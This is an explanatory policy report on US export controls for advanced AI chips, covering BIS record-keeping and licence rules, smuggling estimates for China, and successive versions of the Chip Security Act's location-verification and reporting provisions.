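# Duties of AI chip owners to verify chip locations, keep ownership records and report missing chips to the US Bureau of Industry and Security

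## Why export enforcement loses sight of AI chips after sale

The United States restricts where companies may send the data-centre processors that train and run advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS added advanced AI chips to the EAR in October 2022. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that the chips are restricted because China uses them in military planning and in designing and testing weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones.

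BIS knows a good deal about chips at export and much less afterwards. A chip can pass through several firms and countries, and in most cases nobody has to tell BIS where it ended up. This has led to interest in requiring chip owners to keep records of their chips, check that they are where the records place them, and report any that are missing. Congress is now considering part of this. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported on 8 December that a senior House Republican had released the text of an annual defence bill with three chip-related measures, and that the House had not yet voted.

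### Which chips the rules cover

BIS gives each type of controlled product an Export Control Classification Number. AI chips fall under number 3A090, and the test for membership is arithmetic. eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the list, defines a chip's "total processing performance" as:

2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

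A chip that performs 300 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, which is the main threshold. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 also falls into the top tier if its performance density, meaning the score divided by the area of its logic silicon in square millimetres, reaches 5.92. This second test covers small chips that are powerful for their size. A lower tier covers somewhat weaker chips. Neither tier covers chips that score below 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so most gaming cards are excluded.

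According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), ECCN 4A090 extends the control to computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain 3A090 chips. A chip therefore remains controlled after it is mounted in a server.

Controlled chips can still be exported legally, and whether a seller needs a licence depends mostly on the destination. The printed rule is misleading on this point. In August 2026 the control list still showed a worldwide licence requirement for top-tier chips, a remnant of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, that announcement in practice restored the position of December 2024, with sales open to many countries but strictly controlled for China and the other countries in three BIS groupings (D:1, D:4 and D:5). BIS denies applications for China by default,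 according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), but there are exceptions. BIS has since opened a capped route for one Nvidia model, the H200, which *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* discusses.

As a result, the same server can be shipped to one country without a licence but needs one to be sent on to the next.

### What counts as a movement

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three kinds of regulated movement. An export is a shipment out of the United States, such as a server sent from California to Malaysia. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as when the Malaysian buyer sends the server on to Thailand. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user (the party that will actually receive and use the item) within a foreign country, such as when the buyer instead gives the server to another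 Malaysian firm to run. A shipment that only passes through Malaysia on its way to China counts as an export to China.

Diversion means transferring chips to a place, user or use that the authorization does not allow. It can happen without the chips crossing a border or even moving, as when a new end user takes over a rack of servers without the necessary permission.

BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* states that a US-origin item remains subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) no matter how many times it is resold. The EAR also cover certain foreign-made products that are the direct product of specified US technology or software, which can include chips designed by an American firm and fabricated abroad.

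The regulations treat some changes in spacecraft ownership as exports or reexports in themselves, but they do not do the same for chips. A sale that leaves chips in the same racks with the same end user therefore appears not to count as an export, reexport or in-country transfer, even though a different company is now responsible for the hardware.

### From designer to data centre

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, sells some of its chips directly to the firms that will run them, some to server builders such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, and some through distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only a few large distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro. These distributors rarely deal with the final customer and instead sell to many small resellers around the world.

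The buyer at the end of this chain is the chip owner. It may run its own data centre or rent space in someone else's, and it may also rent out computing power to customers. The exporter, the chip owner, the data centre operator and the user of the computing power can be four different companies in four different countries.

BIS has fairly good information about chips at the point of export. The exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment's details electronically before the goods leave, and BIS can read those filings. BIS also has a licence application, which states the quantity and the end user, but only if the destination requires a licence. Both sources record what exporters shipped or planned to ship. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, adding these records up gives cumulative shipments, not the stock on site today. If an owner has received 5,000 chips over three years, BIS can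 in principle work out that total, but it cannot tell from the paperwork how many are still on site.

BIS has even less information about resales abroad. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a new requirement to notify BIS of reexports and ownership transfers as well as exports. BIS may also send officials to check on goods after delivery, but they work in another country's jurisdiction and, as far as possible, within its laws.

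Companies can be legally responsible for chips that BIS has lost track of. Under the current rules, Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. If a transaction shows warning signs, the seller must inquire and cannot escape liability by ignoring them. Foreign resellers are also liable, but they are the hardest for BIS to reach, because tracing chips through a foreign company requires access to its records and perhaps its premises, which is impractical without its government's cooperation.

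BIS has tried to strengthen checks before sale. In its 2025 guidance, it tells sellers to be wary of customers who bought no AI chips before October 2022, deliveries with no known installation address, and data centres that cannot affirm that they have the power and cooling for the chips they order. It suggests written attestations and site visits.

Such screening works best against crude schemes. The CNAS report assumes two routes in its smuggling model. In the first, shell companies buy modest quantities of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the second, smugglers set up a genuine cloud provider, which buys chips in bulk from a server builder or chip maker, keeps some and reexports the rest. Because this provider has a real address and server racks, it may look legitimate at the time of sale, and the fraud becomes visible only if someone counts the chips later.

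### How many chips have gone astray

No one has counted the smuggled chips. The published figures are very wide ranges, estimated with models that extrapolate from known cases.

The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, and calculates a total. The spread of these totals gives the estimate. The inputs are based on press reports where those exist. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock figures that some sellers gave implied around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though CNAS considers this data patchy and likely unreliable. If the median is about right,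 smuggling supplied about a tenth of the computing capacity for training AI models that China acquired that year, within a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the newest cumulative estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one newer chip can count as more than one. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

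Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The supply-side estimate started with the chips alleged in indictments and news reports to have left lawful channels in 2024 and 2025, which totaled close to 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total to account for false or overstated allegations, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, reaching a median of about 530,000. For the demand-side estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each might handle and added an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors, reaching about 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the first. It is still close to the second because both distributions have long tails of very high values, and averaging draws from them raises the median.

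| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

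Epoch AI compiled all the figures in the table. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not all independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, projected forward from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions for much of its own model of the grey market.

The supply-side figure depends heavily on a guess about what share of diversion is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. It concedes that the evidence is not enough to determine the true share within that range. The rate is also applied to a narrow base, about nine-tenths of which comes from two alleged schemes. In one of them, a company allegedly imported more chips than Nvidia found at the company's sites, and the model allows for the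 possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is a very large quantity of hardware. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through routes including university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. But policy-makers cannot use estimates with a fivefold spread to tell whether enforcement is improving.

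### The three duties

Better information would have to come from the people who hold the chips. An ownership record shows who has each chip by listing every receipt, transfer, repair and disposal by serial number and site. Location verification checks that the chips are where the record says they are, through inspection, video, recall of a sample or a timed electronic signal. In a missing-batch report, the owner tells BIS about chips it still cannot locate or explain after a set time for checking. The order matters because inspectors need a record to compare with the chips in the racks, and owners can report a shortfall only after checking for one.

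Current law imposes only part of the record-keeping duty. Exporters must keep records of their transactions, but Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rule does not cover inventory logs, which BIS requires only of Data Center Validated End Users, a class of data centres that it approves in advance. Everything else is only proposed, chiefly in the Chip Security Act, which AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists among the measures in the defence bill. Even there, the duty to report missing chips is tentative, since a June amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) provides only that the final rule "may include" one.

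## What present rules already require of exporters and owners

Most record-keeping duties under the EAR concern individual transactions, not the stock of chips a company holds. BIS can demand more from companies that need a licence. It has a separate programme in which data centres agree to report regularly in return for easier access to chips.

### Paperwork for each transaction

BIS's *Recordkeeping*, the text of part 762 of the EAR as of August 2026, sets out the general recordkeeping rules. They cover exports from the United States and any known reexport, in-country transfer or diversion that follows. They apply to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in such a transaction, including freight forwarders and other agents, and to people abroad if another provision of the EAR requires them to keep records. A Malaysian company that only buys and runs chips may therefore have no duties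 under part 762.

The parties must keep all contracts, correspondence, notes, account books, financial records and any other records "pertaining to" the transaction that they have "made or obtained". The last category might cover an inventory log that a company already has, but part 762 does not require a company to start one.

The rules are stricter for certain exported firearms, for which BIS requires the parties to keep records of the serial number, make, model and calibre. Companies may discard warranty certificates for most goods, but they must keep those for certain firearms if the certificate is for an address outside the United States. These certificates can link a particular weapon to its owner after the sale. The EAR therefore contain a precedent for tracking goods by serial number, though BIS has not extended it to chips.

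Companies must keep their records for five years after the export, any known reexport, transfer or diversion, or the end of the transaction, whichever comes last. For example, a server builder in California that completes a sale of 800 chips to a Malaysian cloud firm in March 2025 can normally discard its records in March 2030. If it learns that in June 2027 the cloud firm transferred some of the chips to another company, it must keep the records until June 2032. If it never learns of the transfer, the March 2030 date still applies.

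Companies that store digital images of their records must be able to find all records of a transaction by the name of a party, the country or a document number, but they need not be able to search by serial number. Investigators who find a smuggled chip in Shenzhen may therefore be unable to trace its sale from the serial number alone.

BIS can ask to see any of these records. If a company in the United States refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and the Commerce Department can ask a court to enforce it. People abroad who have to keep records must also produce them on request, but part 762 mentions subpoenas only for people in the United States.

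Exporters submit an electronic filing called Electronic Export Information before shipment, and the Census Bureau's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents* says all parties to the export must keep the shipping documents for five years from the date of export. The filing covers goods that leave the United States, so a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia does not require one.

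### What sellers must find out

Many chip restrictions depend on whether a seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness if a person wilfully avoids the facts, which it calls "self-blinding".

A seller that receives an order for 500 chips to be delivered to a private house, for example, has to ask why. It can ship the chips if the answer settles the doubt. If it ships them without asking and they end up in China, BIS can argue that the seller knew they would.

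In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that helps define the warning signs of chip diversion. According to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025), it lists eleven signs in customers' behaviour, including commercial orders from residential addresses and companies with little online presence. It also advises cloud providers to confirm that they are not serving customers headquartered in China. A month earlier, Singapore had warned companies not to use the city-state to evade other countries' chip controls. The BIS guidance did not create a duty to keep records or file reports, but it makes it harder for a seller to claim that it missed an obvious sign.

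Sellers also need to know who ultimately controls the buyer. A November 2023 rule requires a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips are going. After BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, some doubted whether the November 2023 rule still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A seller therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, even if it would not need one to supply a Singaporean company there.

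These rules encourage sellers to look closely at a customer before a sale, but do much less to make anyone check on the chips afterwards. The ban on self-blinding does not require owners to count their chips, because an owner that has never done so and has no particular reason to suspect a problem is not wilfully avoiding the facts.

### Conditions attached to a licence

When a sale needs a licence, BIS can attach licence conditions that bind the buyer as well as the exporter. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could use such conditions to make exporters verify where their chips are. BIS does not publish individual licences, so outsiders cannot tell how many owners already have to count their chips under such conditions.

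The conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China are public because BIS wrote them into the regulations. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. To qualify, the applicant has to provide a good deal of information about the buyer:

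- how the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out forbidden ones;
- the physical security at the site;
- a list of any intended remote users that are located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

The applicant must also have an independent laboratory in the United States test every shipment before it leaves, although the laboratory may test a representative sample of a batch. The laboratory checks that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims, but it does not track them afterward.

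The published conditions do not require anyone to count the chips or report their location once they are in China, or to tell BIS if some disappear. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that this will be easy, since buyers can redirect chips after import and hide the real beneficiary behind a shell company. They cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

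### Licences for more countries and for remote access

In November 2026, BIS greatly increased the number of sales that need a licence. Its interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, added a licence requirement for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had never enforced.

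Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from the five-country requirement if BIS receives certain reports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the exporter, reexporter or transferor must make these reports. An American cloud company that receives chips in Malaysia and keeps them therefore does not appear to have its own reporting duty under this exemption.

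The other new requirement is that a seller must get a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres networked to work as a unit count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

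This requirement can apply to an owner long after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, lawfully buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a subsidiary of a Chinese company. No chip has moved, but the rented share is now above the threshold. BIS states that the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must then obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if that party took no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already providing computing power above the threshold to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

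To comply, an owner needs to know who its customers are, who owns those customers and how much computing power each one uses, but not where every chip is. A data centre owner could keep perfect customer records and still not know what happened to 200 chips that left its storeroom.

The rule may still lead to better inventories indirectly, because BIS can set conditions when it grants a licence. Buyers in Malaysia and Singapore that could previously order chips without a licence may now have to accept such conditions. The rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS could still change it.

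### Data centres that BIS approves in advance

The Validated End User programme comes closest to the duties the current proposals would give owners. It originally let trusted companies in China and India receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (BIS, 2024) opened it to data centres in October 2024. In return for easier access to chips, an approved data centre has to tell BIS what it holds and let officials in to check.

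Under the rules in force in May 2026, BIS required data centres to report their current inventory of items received, with the dates of receipt, by 15 January and 15 July each year. Some also had to list their customers. When BIS launched the programme, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that data centres would also have to state who had received the items.

Companies that reexport chips to approved data centres must also file reports on the same schedule, listing each recipient's name and address and the quantity and value of the goods. BIS can compare these with the data centres' reports. If resellers report sending 3,000 chips to a data centre between January and June, but its inventory has grown by only 2,400, the other 600 are unaccounted for.

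The comparison is limited, however, because the provisions on these reports do not mention serial numbers. A data centre could apparently satisfy them with a count, which can show that 600 chips are missing, but not which ones or whether someone has replaced missing chips with others of the same model.

Officials can check the reports in person. BIS's *Information Required in Requests for VEU Authorization* (June 2026 text) requires applicants to describe their record-keeping system and sign a statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS may also review the records themselves, including on site. This makes inspections easier to arrange than at an ordinary data centre, whose owner may have no agreement with the US government.

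The programme also requires data centres to use their chips only at their own approved facilities. The November 2024 text of BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* already banned in-country transfers except to another approved location of the same company. If a chip is found anywhere else, the owner has to show that it had separate permission to move it.

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule made the programme much more demanding. It created a "universal" authorization, which could cover data centres in many countries and was for companies from the United States and its close allies, and a "national" authorization, which covered a single country. The chip owner was supposed to apply for the universal authorization, and if another company operated the chips, that company needed its own authorization. Applicants for the national version had to explain how they could verify that chips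 had not left the country, for example by measuring how quickly the chips responded to nearby secure servers.

BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, part of the same rule, also required companies to report every six months on the chips at each facility, including any they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. Companies had to keep records for five years and dispose of old chips in a verifiable way. Holders of the universal authorization had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

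The national authorization capped how much computing power a company could install in a country, but BIS did not count lost or resold chips toward the cap. An owner that secretly sold chips to smugglers could therefore have reported them as lost and bought replacements without using up more of its allowance. BIS would have had to investigate reported losses, not just subtract them from the total, to prevent this.

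BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so these stricter duties are best read as a detailed draft of what it was prepared to ask of owners. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept a few provisions on other matters. The programme is therefore probably close to its October 2024 form again, with semi-annual inventories and on-site reviews but without the full chip accounting. It is unclear whether BIS has ever approved a data centre under the programme, and there is little evidence of how well the reports work or what they cost.

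### Lost and stolen chips

Part 762 does not require companies to tell BIS that chips are missing. Companies must keep records of any diversion they know about, but they only have to send those records to BIS if it asks. The export filing does not cover chips that go missing later, because the exporter completes it before the chips leave.

The nearest thing to a reporting duty was in the guidelines under the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS would have required approved data centres to report "any theft, loss, or tampering incidents" within 30 days. But this requirement appeared in a paragraph on security during shipment, so it mainly covered chips lost on the way to the data centre. The loss of chips already installed there would have shown up in the next six-monthly accounting, perhaps months later.

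The rules for the Validated End User programme also require companies to promptly report any "material or substantive change" to what they told BIS in their application. The loss of a large batch of chips might count as such a change, but the rules do not mention losses, and they set no minimum number of chips or deadline in days for reporting them.

A company that thinks it may have broken the rules can also report itself to BIS, hoping for a lighter penalty, under the voluntary self-disclosure procedure in section 764.5 of the EAR. Once it has done so, it may not destroy the related records without permission, even after five years.

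Voluntary disclosure of violations is a poor substitute for a duty to report losses. If thieves take 300 chips from a warehouse in Bangkok, the owner may not have broken any export rule and so may have nothing to disclose. It will probably call the police and its insurer, but BIS may not hear about the theft. An owner that secretly sold the chips to a buyer in China would have a violation to disclose, but also a strong reason to keep quiet. Other owners cannot tell whether their chips were stolen, sold by an employee or lost through bad bookkeeping, and have to decide whether to invite an investigation into a violation that may not exist. A duty to report would spare them that decision because it would apply whenever chips were missing, whatever the reason.

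The table compares the three duties with the law as of December 2026.

| Duty | Who has obligations now | What they must do | What is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership record | Parties to exports and known later transfers who are under US jurisdiction or subject to another EAR record-keeping provision | Keep transaction records for five years and produce them on request | A general duty to keep an inventory by serial number and site |
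| Ownership record | Data centres with Validated End User status | Report their inventory to BIS twice a year | An explicit requirement to list serial numbers |
| Location verification | Data centres with Validated End User status | Allow on-site reviews by US officials | A duty on owners to make regular checks themselves |
| Location verification | Licence holders and other parties bound by a licence | Meet any conditions on checks that BIS sets | A standard condition for all AI chips |
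| Missing-batch report | No one under a general rule | Nothing, though a company may disclose its own suspected violations | A duty to report losses, a minimum number of chips and a deadline |

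## What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to mandate some method of checking whether exported AI chips have ended up illegally in China or another arms-embargoed country. It would also allow, but not require, BIS to keep a central record of these chips and to make companies report any they cannot account for.

Congress had not enacted the Act by 9 December 2026. It is part of the annual defence bill, whose negotiated text came out on 8 December. Unless otherwise noted, this section describes the version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered on 28 June. The negotiators may have changed the wording since.

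### How the Act reached the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025, and Huizenga introduced a companion bill in the House that month. According to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, the House bill had seven original cosponsors from both parties, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026.

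The Act's supporters then tried to attach it to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that senators would include the Act and two other export-control bills in a package of changes to their version. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Two days later, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China had condemned the plan.

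The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. It is not clear whether that version included Huizenga's amendment.

The Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, was the last obstacle to including the three bills in the joint text. On 3 December its chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text five days later. The full package, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also covers submarines, water projects and forest management, so few members of Congress are likely to decide their vote on the chip provisions alone.

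Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the House Rules Committee would take up the defence bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days. But Techkoll also reported fears that lawmakers would tie the bill to a stopgap budget, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

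The Act changed considerably, and many of the changes first appeared in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a redraft dated 15 July 2025.

| Provision | Bill of May 2025 | Draft of July 2025 | Amendment of 28 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
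| Accepted methods | Any technical or physical security mechanism | The same, with four kinds listed | The same four kinds, with attestation open to more companies |
| Reports to BIS | Mandatory, on "credible information" | Mandatory, on "credible information" | At BIS's discretion, on a failure to confirm |
| Who must supply data for BIS's record, if asked | Holders of a licence or other authorization | Holders of a licence or other authorization | Companies in many roles, from design to physical security |
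| Waiver | None | Yes, with seven days' notice to Congress | Yes, with 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Limits on what the Act directs | None | No kill switch or hardware-based location check | No kill switch, physical hardware change or duty for chips in the United States |

### From finding chips to ruling out China

The first bill would have required every covered chip to have a security mechanism for verifying its location before anyone exported, reexported or transferred it. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 had a narrower aim. It required a mechanism that enabled "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The June amendment has the same aim and defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo,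 such as China, or any other country that Commerce chooses.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company secretly sends 400 chips to Thailand without the licence it needs. A check on where the chips are should reveal this, but one that only has to rule out China might not, even if a smuggler now has the chips and plans to send them on. Commerce could add to the list of countries a check must rule out, but it would have to foresee which ones smugglers would use.

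However, the narrower aim makes the requirement easier to meet, because a method that can only narrow a chip's location to Southeast Asia may be good enough.

The June amendment also weakened the requirement in a less obvious way. The March version required chips to have a mechanism "to the maximum extent practicable", but the amended version required one only as far as this was consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself would make to Congress. Commerce must recommend methods that would detect smuggling effectively, but they must also be technically feasible and cost-effective and preserve American technological leadership. If the department disliked the Act, it could therefore recommend modest checks and would then have to require only those.

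The requirement applies to chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a country, so it appears not to cover chips already in foreign data centres when the rule takes effect, unless they move again or change end user. An owner with 5,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones in the same building might have to arrange checks on only the new ones.

### The four accepted methods

The June amendment lists four kinds of mechanism that could satisfy the requirement. The first is a periodic audit or inventory of the chips at the end user's approved site. The amendment does not specify who should carry it out or how often, and Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random.

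The second is owner attestation, a signed statement that all of a company's chips are accounted for. Companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries and any other company that Commerce considers reliable could use it. An American company would have to verifiably certify that it has continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The certification would cover repairs only if the company or a subsidiary carries them out or directly supervises them.

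In the July 2025 draft, only American companies and their subsidiaries could attest, and the condition covered only control and operation of the chips. Adding repair and disposal makes it harder for a data centre employee to record working chips as broken or scrapped and then sell them. Foreign companies can now attest too, but the condition still refers only to American ones, apparently because the drafters did not update it. Commerce would have to decide what a reliable company in, say, Japan must certify.

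The third method, which the amendment calls "ping-based location verification", is a timed signal between the chip and a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. It would work through software or firmware, the device's low-level code. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a sponsor claims Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

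The fourth is any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce determines can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern. This could include methods that the bill does not name, such as video inspection of serial numbers.

The four methods are alternatives, so an owner would not have to use them all. Commerce could vary the required methods by region and company, depending on the risk of diversion. It might accept a yearly attestation from a large American cloud company in Germany but demand both audits and timed signals from a new company in Malaysia. It could also be much more lenient, for example by accepting attestations from nearly everyone.

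How much the Act would improve on current law therefore depends largely on this choice. A strict version would give BIS independent evidence of where chips are, while a lenient one would give it more paperwork from the companies it is trying to check.

### What would trigger a report

The first bill contained a clear duty to report. Anyone with a licence or other authorization to export, reexport or transfer a chip had to tell BIS promptly on obtaining "credible information" that:

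- the chip was somewhere other than the place given in the application;
- someone had diverted it to a different user;
- someone had tampered with it or tried to, for example by faking its location.

The July 2025 draft kept this duty. The June 2026 amendment replaced it with a duty to report "whenever chip security mechanisms fail to confirm" that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern. Companies would first get a reasonable time, set by the final rule, to check or repair the mechanism. They would still have to report evidence of tampering.

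The new trigger is better suited to missing chips. Suppose 200 of an owner's 2,000 chips stop answering timed signals. They may be in Shenzhen, or they may be broken, switched off or behind a faulty network connection. Under the first bill, the owner probably would not have to report them, because it has no credible information that they are in the wrong place. Under the June wording, it would have to report them if it could not resolve the matter in the time allowed.

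A company could also have avoided the first bill's duty by learning as little as possible. A server builder that never asks customers about their chips rarely gets credible information about those chips. Once a rule requires regular checks, a company cannot easily ignore a failed one.

But the new wording leaves out some forms of diversion. If the Malaysian owner transferred its chips to another local company without permission, the chips would be with the wrong user, and the first bill would have required a licence holder that found out to report it. Under the June amendment, an audit or signal could confirm that the chips were still in Malaysia, and nobody would have to report the transfer.

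The amendment also refers to a failure to confirm the status of "any" covered product. Read literally, this could require a company to report a single dead chip. How often companies had to report would depend largely on how long BIS gave them to investigate and whether it set a minimum number of chips for a report.

The more important change is that Commerce would no longer have to impose the reporting duty. The 17 June version of the amendment would have required Commerce to include the duty in its final rule, but under the 28 June version the rule "may include" it. Commerce could then require companies to check their chips but not to tell BIS when a check fails. BIS would have to ask for the results or find the problem itself, much as it does now under the record-keeping rules.

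If the negotiators kept the wording of 28 June, the Act would allow Commerce to create the duty but not require it. Commerce might still do so, since a check that nobody reports on has limited value to BIS.

### A central record of chips

All three full versions would let Commerce verify a chip's owner and location after export, and keep a record of covered chips that includes each one's location and current end user. This record would amount to a chip registry, but no version would require Commerce to create it. The versions also would not directly require owners to keep their own records by serial number, though in practice owners would need something similar to complete an audit or sign an honest attestation.

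The versions differ in whom Commerce could ask for information. The first bill covered only those who had received a licence or other authorization. These are mostly sellers, who may know little about what happened to the chips later. The June 2026 version covered almost everyone who deals with a chip on its way to a foreign country, from the firms that design and make it to its sellers, distributors, exporters and guards. Under that version, Commerce could, for example, ask Nvidia for serial numbers, a distributor for the names of its resellers, and a security contractor for a log of what left the building.

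A record of chips' owners and locations could show that two companies had claimed the same chip, or that a chip seized in Hong Kong was supposed to be in Jakarta. But the Act would let BIS demand information only about chips "being exported", reexported or transferred, even though it would let BIS verify the location of chips that companies have already sent abroad. BIS might therefore be able to inspect an older chip but struggle to use the Act to make its owner supply details for the record.

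The amendment requires the record to include each chip's location and end user, but not its owner or serial number. Commerce could add both when it writes the rules, and it could hardly keep a record of individual chips without some identifier.

### How long it would take

The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification and reports. The June amendment gives it a year and adds several steps. The table shows the latest date for each step if the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026.

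| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Start assessing possible methods | On enactment | 31 December 2026 |
| Report recommendations to Congress | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Propose a rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Issue the final rule and require the first mechanisms | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| Finish the first review of possible improvements | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
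| Require improved mechanisms, if Commerce wants them | Two years after the review | 31 December 2030 |

Under the first bill, the initial requirement would have been due by 29 June 2027.

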